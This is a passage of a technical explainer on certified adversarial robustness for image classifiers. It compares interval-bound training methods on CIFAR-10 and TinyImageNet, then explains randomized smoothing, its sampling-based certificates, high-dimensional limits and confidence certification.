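| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
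| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 22.14 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. The clean accuracy of the best certified networks is therefore about 11 percentage points lower at 2/255 and at least 35 points lower at 8/255.

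At 8/255, Mao, Balauca and Vechev used an improved form of adversarial training to get a network with 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack. Their MTL-IBP network had 54.28% and 36.02%. A developer who chooses MTL-IBP therefore loses about 25 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of accuracy under attack in exchange for a proof of robustness on 35.41% of images.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

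Every certified training method has settings that raise standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, or the reverse. Earlier papers usually compared a single configuration of each method, so a method could look better because its developers had chosen a different compromise. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, called Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the curve if no other configuration found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

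They searched for these configurations with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They allowed 300 trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100. During the search they estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete methods. Afterwards they ran α,β-CROWN on representative configurations from each curve, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search showed that developers had undertuned the older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and 4 points of certified accuracy over its 2024 result. One reason was the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss, which mattered for both IBP and CROWN-IBP but had been dropped in later work. The newer methods also improved, with the largest gain for SABR on TinyImageNet. At small radii, SABR generally gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified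 accuracy.

Progress has stalled at radius 8/255, where the best certified accuracy in the table is only about 3 points above what Gowal and colleagues reported. All four methods contribute to the combined trade-off curve, and their 2026 certified accuracies in the table are within about 1.1 points of one another. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant because repeated training runs vary by that much.

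Published figures are also too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with 20% of the training images set aside for validation, the resulting curves were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The 2026 columns above are therefore optimistic estimates of how the networks would do on new images, and the same concern applies to the 2024 columns.

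### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In practice, the most successful methods use IBP, which gives the loosest bounds. This is surprising because tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case and so should produce better networks. According to Mao, Balauca and Vechev, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes IBP's advantage to the other methods' losses, which jump or react too strongly to small changes in the weights and so make gradient-based training difficult.

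CROWN's bounds can jump because of its rule for unstable ReLUs. If a neuron's input z ranges over [−0.50, 0.51], the positive part is longer, so CROWN bounds the output h with h ≥ z, which gives a lower bound of −0.50. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the range to [−0.51, 0.50], CROWN switches to h ≥ 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases, and its bounds never jump as the weights change.

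This explains why IBP is easy to train with, but not why IBP training reduces accuracy so much. Mao, Müller and colleagues connect the drop in accuracy to tightness. In a network of two linear layers, IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons change the output in the same direction. The two-neuron example violates this condition because x₂ lowers one neuron and raises the other.

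The condition severely restricts what a network can compute. A network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights has d² combined effects of an input on an output, but a developer can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of them. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100. Networks with ReLUs are less restricted, but training them to have tight bounds moves them toward the same restriction.

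Mao, Müller and colleagues compare PGD, SABR, IBP, COLT and IBP-R on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no IBP bounds, and IBP-R adds a mild IBP penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
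| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, but the relationship between tightness and certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R certifies the most images although its tightness is only 0.033, because a strong verifier can make up for loose IBP bounds. At 8/255, the two methods with tightness above 0.9 certify the most.

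The size of the box a method propagates during training largely determines how tight the network's bounds are. This helps explain SABR's success, because its smaller box constrains the weights less. When Mao, Müller and colleagues reduced λ, which sets the size of the box, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached about 0.4. Reducing it further made the network harder to certify.

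Tightness at the start of training also depends on architecture. It falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width, so training has to tighten the bounds of a wide network less than those of a deep one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers but kept rising with width. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy on test images at 2/255 only slightly, from 62.84% to 63.28%.

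### What interval bounds can prove in principle

The accuracy gap might come from poor training, or IBP itself might rule out good networks. Theorems point in both directions.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that IBP's bounds on the network lie within that tolerance of the function's true range. So if a robust classifier exists as a continuous function with a clear margin, a network that IBP can certify exists too. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this network or that it will be of practical size. A later result, which Mao, Müller and colleagues cite, shows that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

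Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on IBP that applies even to three points on a line. The points −2, 0 and 2 are labelled −1, +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is its decision. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier would keep its decision around each point at every radius below 1. Such classifiers exist, but IBP fails to certify each of them at some radius below 1.

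The proof has three steps.

1. The output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two such points, IBP's range for some slightly smaller interval between them already contains that output.
3. So there is a radius below 1 at which IBP's range around the point 0 includes the value 0, and the certificate fails.

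This is consistent with the favourable theorem because the impossibility applies only to a single network that IBP must certify at every radius below 1. At a fixed radius of 0.9, a continuous function can equal +1 within 0.9 of the middle point and −1 within 0.9 of the outer points. By the favourable theorem, some network has IBP bounds within 0.5 of that function's range, so IBP certifies all three points. The same argument works at radius 0.99 with a different network.

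A stronger limit holds at a fixed radius for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels lie 2 apart on a line, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (the brackets mean rounding up), which is nine points at α = 0.5. Robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of points, so the limit comes from IBP.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. Their theorems give this explanation limited support, because benchmarks use deep networks at one fixed radius, and neither theorem rules out a good network in that setting. Better training might find one, although the stalled results at 8/255 suggest that current methods will not do so easily.

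### What certified accuracy says about one image

Suppose an operator deploys the 2024 MTL-IBP network, which has 78.82% clean accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255, and runs a verifier on each new image. If the verifier succeeds, changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels cannot alter the image's label, and this proof would be just as strong if the network's certified accuracy were 20%.

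If the verifier fails, the test-set average of 64.41% is not the probability that this decision is robust, because failures cluster on particular images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared six certified networks on 10,000 MNIST images at radius 0.1. All six failed to certify 93 of the images, and all six certified 9,743. If the failures were independent, all six would be expected to fail on almost none of the images and to certify 9,062.

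The figure also doesn't show how often a certified label is correct, because it leaves out certificates for wrong labels.

Certified accuracy also depends on the time available for verification. De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 63.24% at 2/255 with complete verification, but Kaulen and colleagues list only 51.35% for it with faster incomplete methods. A system that must answer quickly may therefore fail to certify about 19% of the images counted as certified in the published figure. At 8/255 the difference was less than 1 percentage point, because training at the larger radius leaves fewer images that only a slow verifier can certify.

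All these figures assume that the classifier picks the class with the highest logit, however small its lead. An operator might instead require a lead of at least 0.4 before acting automatically. If the proven lower bound on the lead is 0.3, the certificate guarantees the label but not the automatic action. Published certified accuracy does not show how many images are in this group. A complete verifier can stop once it proves that the lead stays above zero, so the operator would have to run it again with the new threshold.

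## An ImageNet classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise

Interval and linear bounds track every neuron in a network, which becomes impractical for large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing only uses the network to classify noisy copies of the input, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or design. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs.

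### A vote over noisy copies

Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The Gaussian noise ε changes every number in the input by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the standard deviation is half the distance from black to white. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers, so this noise moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1.

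The score here is the vote share p, the probability that f labels a noisy copy with a given class. A copy that f labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.51 counts as one full vote, the same as a copy it labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.99.

Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) proved the first guarantee for this kind of classifier using inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Li, Chen and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius. Both results understated how robust the smoothed classifier was. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

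### How far the vote share can fall

The proof uses the function Φ(z), the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into z, a signed distance from the mean. For example, Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of an image x as "cat", and an attacker then moves x by an ℓ2 distance r. The noise is now centred on the altered image, so the share classified as "cat" may be lower. To find the lowest possible share, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier whose share on the original image is still p.

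1. The worst classifier votes "cat" on points that are common among noisy copies of the original and rare among noisy copies of the altered image. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests, ranking points by the ratio of these two probability densities gives the lowest possible share.
2. Both clouds of noise have the same width, so the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore votes "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Such a region is called a half-space.
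3. The half-space contains a share p of the original's noisy copies, so its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, which reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r.

Dividing this distance by σ and applying Φ gives the guarantee:

vote share after the attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.99, the decision boundary of the worst classifier is 1.163 from the input. An attack of size 0.5 can reduce that distance to 0.663, or 1.33 standard deviations, so the vote share is still at least 0.908.

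The argument uses no information about f except the share p. The bound is exact if f is a linear classifier. For other classifiers, the share may fall more slowly, but p alone is not enough to prove that it does.

### A radius for any threshold

Suppose a system decides "above" when the vote share exceeds a threshold t. The decision cannot change as long as the guaranteed share stays above t, which holds for every attack smaller than

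R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t))

For a decision of "below", the two terms are swapped. In ordinary classification, a class with probability above 1/2 must be the top class, so t = 1/2 is enough. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For a class that leads with less than half of the votes, Cohen and colleagues prove a version that uses the top class's share p_A and the runner-up's share p_B:

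R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, this radius is about 0.15, while the formula for t = 1/2 gives no certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the choice of formula matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

### Estimating the share by sampling

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples in a procedure called CERTIFY:

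1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and guess that the most frequent class is the top class.
2. Draw a much larger fresh sample, usually n = 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p. This is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of only α.
4. If the lower bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

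The fresh sample is needed because the guessed class may have come first in the initial sample by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989, which gives a radius of about 1.145. One sampling run serves every threshold and every distance, because all the results follow from the same lower bound:

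| Threshold on the vote share | Certified radius for "above" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.566 |
| 0.5 | 1.145 |
| 0.9 | 0.504 |
| 0.95 | 0.323 |
| 0.99 | none |

The certificate fails at a threshold of 0.99, but it still proves that the vote share stays above 0.90 for every change of up to 0.5.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), or 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.91. This is the largest radius CERTIFY can return with these settings, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and is therefore robust at any distance. The cap is 3.81σ and rises very slowly with the number of samples. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

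Certifying a small radius takes far fewer samples. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the certified radius is still about 0.99, compared with 1.145 for 99,000 votes out of 100,000.

### Error rates and abstentions

Apart from rounding errors, interval bounds always hold, but CERTIFY can return a false certificate if its random sample contains unusually many votes for the top class. The probability of this is at most α for each input.

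With α = 0.001, an operator who certifies a million inputs should expect at most 1,000 false certificates, and nothing indicates which ones they are. The actual number is probably lower, because a certificate based on a slightly overstated share can still be true if the classifier is more robust than the worst case in the proof. The operator can keep the chance of any false certificate among the million below 1% by setting α to 0.00000001. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the example with 99,000 votes, the radius falls from 1.145 to 1.13, and the cap falls from 1.91 to 1.78. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

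The operator must also compute the decision by sampling. PREDICT, a procedure that takes less computation than certification, returns the most frequent class if it leads the runner-up clearly enough, and abstains otherwise. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction for an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds. PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can raise these rates without breaking the certificate. An attack slightly smaller than the certified radius may lower the vote share to just over 1/2, where g still returns the right class but PREDICT usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin between the classes, which the threshold formula provides. With a threshold of 0.6, the radius in the example is about 1.02, and within that distance PREDICT with 1,000 copies would abstain about once in a thousand runs.

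### The ImageNet result of 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested randomized smoothing with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A random guess among the 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

Researchers usually report the best noise level for each radius, so these figures come from different classifiers. The 49% comes from σ = 0.25, which gave 67% accuracy on unaltered images but cannot certify any radius above 0.95. The 12% comes from σ = 1.0, which gave only 44% accuracy on unaltered images. An operator has to choose one noise level and accept its results at every radius.

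The paper's summary table lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5. With the stated 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91, so the figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.0.

### Training for noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. Ordinary training doesn't include noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images.

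Later methods change the training further. Salman and colleagues (2019) trained the classifier on images altered to fool its smoothed version. Jeong and Shin (2020) added a penalty for giving different answers to noisy copies of the same image. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of this penalty on ImageNet with a variant of Gaussian noise. The penalty raised certified accuracy from 47.0% to 49.8% at radius 0.5, and from 13.7% to 19.1% at radius 2.0.

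### Removing the noise first

Carlini and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier instead of training a classifier on noisy images. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. It cleans each noisy copy, and the classifier's label for the cleaned image counts as one vote. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. The certificate covers the vote of the combined system, not the pretrained classifier on its own.

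*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this setup to ImageNet with the BEiT-large classifier, which is 88.6% accurate on ordinary validation images. The paper compares several ways of denoising on 250 photographs at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy. On images the system usually classifies correctly, the extra votes push the vote share closer to 1, and the certified radius grows fastest as that share approaches 1.

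Denoising introduces its own errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images that differ systematically from its training images. The paper proposes training the classifier to handle these differences and claims the best certified accuracy to date against ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

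### Recent figures, and a faster method

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares several smoothing methods, excluding diffusion denoisers, on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at three ℓ2 radii and the time per image.

| Method | Noise in training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds |
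|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | no | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 123.5 |
| Ordinary smoothing | yes | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
| Betting CS | yes | 56.4 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble | yes | 61.2 | 50.1 | 39.6 | 120.3 |
| UCAN | yes | 65.3 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 121.6 |
| LBS | no | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 10.8 |

The ensemble method uses several networks as the base classifier, and UCAN, from 2025, uses asymmetric noise. Betting CS (Voracek, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which allow sampling to stop as soon as there is enough evidence, without raising the error rate. In this comparison, it took about a fifth of the time of ordinary smoothing and certified almost the same share of images.

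Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, is faster still and needs no noise in training. It replaces the noisy copies with an approximation:

1. Run the network once on the clean input, and calculate how its last hidden layer would respond to very small changes.
2. Assume that this response stays linear under the full noise, and describe the resulting logits with a Gaussian distribution. This step also allows for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
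3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing random sets of class probabilities that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and insert a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on this share into the usual radius formula.

Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no computation because it doesn't require running the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image with one compact network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

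But the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class. The confidence bound in LBS covers only the random error of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, and drawing more samples cannot correct a wrong distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the logits vary little. Their theorem contains an unspecified constant and doesn't cover the error of the linear assumption, and the radius calculation doesn't use it. The linear assumption is also meant for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet photograph by an L2 distance of about 194.

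The CIFAR-10 results give a further reason to doubt LBS's radii. Lin and colleagues used the same 110-layer design as Cohen and colleagues, but trained it without noise. Ordinary smoothing without noise training certified a majority for the correct class in 8.4% of images, while LBS reported doing so in 85.4%. If both figures are for the same network, LBS must have overstated the vote share for most of the images it certified. Its radii are therefore estimates, and an operator who needs a guarantee would have to confirm them with real noisy copies.

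*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), an earlier shortcut that trains a second network to predict the vote counts, shows how large such errors can be. For radii of at least 0.25, the predicted radius exceeded the sampled radius for about 19% to 23% of the test images, depending on the network and the noise level. The excess on those images averaged 27% to 37%.

### Changes that invalidate the formula

The half-space proof compares two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, so σ must not change with the input. Some methods choose σ separately for each image to get a larger radius, but a nearby image may then get a different σ and a different class. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example where such a method certifies a radius far above 50, although the prediction changes within that distance.

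Discarding some of the noisy copies can cause a similar failure, for example when a developer counts only the copies on which the network is confident. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine out of ten copies. If one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, it may have only 9% of all the noisy copies. The smoothing theorem limits how quickly that 9% can change, but the 90% can change much faster, because the share of copies the system keeps also depends on the input.

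They demonstrate this with a single number as the input and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the classifier labels 0, and copies above 1, which it labels 1. For the input −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining copies are labeled 0. Inserting this share into the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.191, but the decision changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

Counting every copy solves the problem. Label 0 has 18.4% of all copies and label 1 has 13.6%, so the formula with two shares gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The filtered classifier can stay as it is, because dividing both counts by the same number does not change which label leads. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the ordinary formula is safe when the set of retained points is convex, meaning it contains every straight line between two of its points. The filter in the example has a gap in the middle, so its retained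 set isn't convex. For a published confidence filter, they found verified label changes inside radii computed from the retained votes alone.

### Limits in high dimension

By the conversion in the first section, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on an ImageNet photograph covers an ℓ∞ change of about 0.33/255, or a third of one brightness level per pixel. Covering two levels per pixel requires an ℓ2 radius of about 3.04, and certified accuracy at that radius was no higher than 12% in 2019.

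CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 numbers, so converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius shrinks it less, but certified training still does better against ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers changes of up to two brightness levels in every number. At the slightly larger radius of 0.5, the best result Li and colleagues report is 55.5%, while the MTL-IBP network in the previous section certified 64.41% of images at two levels. At eight levels, the corresponding figures are 18.7% and 35.41%. Converting in the other direction favours smoothing, because an ℓ∞ certificate for two levels guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008.

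Several groups have proved that better noise distributions cannot remove this weakness. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, summarise their results:

- Blum and colleagues showed that certifying high-dimensional images requires noise so strong that the classifier becomes trivial.
- Kumar and colleagues showed that, for certain families of noise, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) as the number of inputs d grows. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, and for ℓ2 the radius doesn't shrink.
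- Yang and colleagues generalised this result, and Wu and colleagues proved an equivalent one for all noise that is equally likely in every direction.

More noise raises the certified radius only up to a point. When the dimension d is high, the length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, so almost no noisy copies land near the original image. If a class occupies a bounded region around the image, strong enough noise moves nearly every copy outside it, and the smoothed classifier stops returning that class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates this effect for simple shapes. For a bounded region, the largest radius that any noise level can certify at the centre falls as the dimension rises. For a cone, the certified radius first grows with σ and then drops to zero, at a smaller σ for narrower cones.

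Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about high-resolution images, because these remain recognisable under more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging over the block divides the noise by four. A classifier could therefore withstand four times the σ and get four times the ℓ2 radius, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. But σ would have to grow with resolution, and even σ = 1.0 reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs to 44%.

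### Using more information about the classifier

The impossibility results concern certificates that rely on the vote share at one noise level. Ettedgui and colleagues argue that such certificates use too little information. Two classifiers can have the same vote share at x but very differently shaped decision boundaries, and the proof must hold for the worst shape.

In one of their examples, the wrong class fills a cone with its tip at the input, the correct class fills the rest of the space, and the noise is uniform within a ball. In high dimensions, a narrow cone contains almost none of the noisy copies, even after an attack. The best possible lower bound on the correct class's vote share therefore approaches 1, while the standard certificate gives a bound near 0.

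They also looked for this gap in real classifiers by slightly increasing the radius of the noise. Wherever the standard certificate is the best possible, a larger radius must lower the vote share. The vote share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, so a better certificate exists for them. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that measuring the vote share under enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true limit. In their general construction, the number of distributions needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

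Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS), a method from Li and colleagues, uses only one extra distribution, which on ImageNet contains only the shorter noise vectors. If the base classifier is right on nearly all of these vectors, the worst-case half-space from the standard proof is impossible, because its boundary would cut through them. If the classifier makes no errors at all on noise up to a certain length, DSRS with modified Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough. This radius grows with image size and gives a constant ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which at σ = 0.5 would be about two and a half brightness levels.

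Sampling removes most of this advantage. Even if all 50,000 noisy copies get the right label, this only proves a share of at least about 99.985%, and Li and colleagues show that allowing for a few errors quickly suppresses the growth with d. With the same total of 100,000 samples as the standard method, DSRS raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 47.0% to 48.4% at radius 0.5, and from 13.7% to 18.7% at radius 2.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the strongest training methods did as well as DSRS or slightly better.

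### Average certified radius as a metric

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can reach any ACR.

A classifier that always outputs "cat" is right on a tenth of the images in a balanced ten-class test set. It gives every noisy copy of an image the same label, so each correctly classified image gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ, and the average certified radius (ACR) is 0.381σ. Raising σ to 10 gives an ACR of 3.81, although the classifier ignores its input.

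ACR also depends mostly on easy inputs, because the radius grows fastest when the vote share is close to 1. With σ = 0.5, raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to the radius of an image that the classifier already handled well. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.13, although it gives a certificate to an image that had none. Drawing more samples also favours easy inputs, because it raises the cap on their radius.

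According to Sun and colleagues, training methods have exploited this unintentionally. The methods raised ACR but consistently made classifiers less robust on hard inputs. To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues discarded hard training images, concentrated on the easy ones, and reached the best ACR on CIFAR-10.

One recommendation is to report the distribution of the correct class's vote share over the test set, which lets a developer work out the certified accuracy for any threshold and radius. At σ = 0.5, for example, certifying that the vote share stays above 0.9 under every change of up to 0.5 requires an initial share of at least 0.989, so the developer counts the images that reach that share.

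## Certifying a classifier's confidence instead of its label

Cohen and colleagues' certificates prove that a label will keep winning the vote over noisy copies, but they don't measure how confident the network is in that label. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe a two-class network that gives 95% of the noisy copies the same label, each time with very low confidence. The certified radius is 1.64σ, however low that confidence is.

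Real networks show the same gap. Kumar and colleagues compared each image's certified radius with its confidence score in two networks that Cohen's group had trained with σ = 0.25, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The radius and the score were almost uncorrelated. Many ImageNet images had a low score and a large radius, and some CIFAR-10 images had a high score and a small radius. An operator who lets a system act only on confident predictions therefore needs a certificate for the confidence score.

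### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Kumar and colleagues take the network's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1, and average it over the Gaussian noise. The predicted class is the one with the highest mean. The Gaussian bound for vote shares also holds for a mean confidence s, so an attack of ℓ2 size r cannot lower that mean below Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ).

In the worst case, the network scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If scores have a different range, such as −1 to 1, the operator first rescales them to 0 to 1. Changing the minus sign in the lower bound to a plus gives an upper bound.

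Suppose the mean confidence is 0.8. An attack of 0.5σ can lower it to 0.63 at worst. The system returns the label if the mean exceeds 0.5, and acts on it without asking a person if the mean exceeds 0.7. These two decisions have different certified radii:

| Decision | Threshold | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Return this label | 0.5 | 0.84σ |
| Act on it automatically | 0.7 | 0.32σ |

For attacks between 0.32σ and 0.84σ, the label is safe but the automatic action is not.

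A class can have the highest mean score even when that score is below 0.5, so Kumar and colleagues also certify the mean margin, which is the class's score minus the highest other score, averaged over the noise. If the mean margin is positive, the class has the highest mean score. A mean margin of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, gives a radius of 0.25σ even if the class's mean score is only 0.45.

### Using the spread of the scores

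The simple bound uses only the mean score, although sampling also reveals the scores' distribution. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that scores 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere and no attack can lower the mean. The simple bound must also hold for a network with the same mean that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it certifies a radius of only 0.13σ at a threshold of 0.5.

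Their second method divides the range of scores into steps and bounds each one separately:

1. Classify m noisy copies and choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, with the same number of sampled scores between each pair of neighbours.
2. For each level, estimate the share pⱼ of copies that score at least sⱼ, and subtract an allowance for sampling error.
3. Apply the Gaussian bound to each share, which gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ).
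4. Multiply each result by the height of its step, sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁ (with s₀ = 0), and add the products to get a lower bound on the mean.
5. Search for the largest r at which this lower bound still exceeds the threshold.

The allowance in the second step comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error at all levels at once. The allowance is √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), or about 0.006 for m = 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

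If the mean confidence is again 0.8, but half of the copies score 0.9 and half score 0.7, then with 100,000 copies the lower bound after an attack of 0.5σ is about 0.74 instead of 0.63. The certified radius for automatic action rises from 0.32σ to about 0.88σ.

Sampling limits the benefit. For the network that always scores 0.55, the method certifies a radius of about 1.17σ at a threshold of 0.5, although the true safe distance is infinite. Even if every copy scores 1.0, the radius at that threshold cannot exceed about 2.5σ, because the allowance for sampling error keeps every estimated share below 0.994. A label certificate with the same number of copies can reach 3.81σ.

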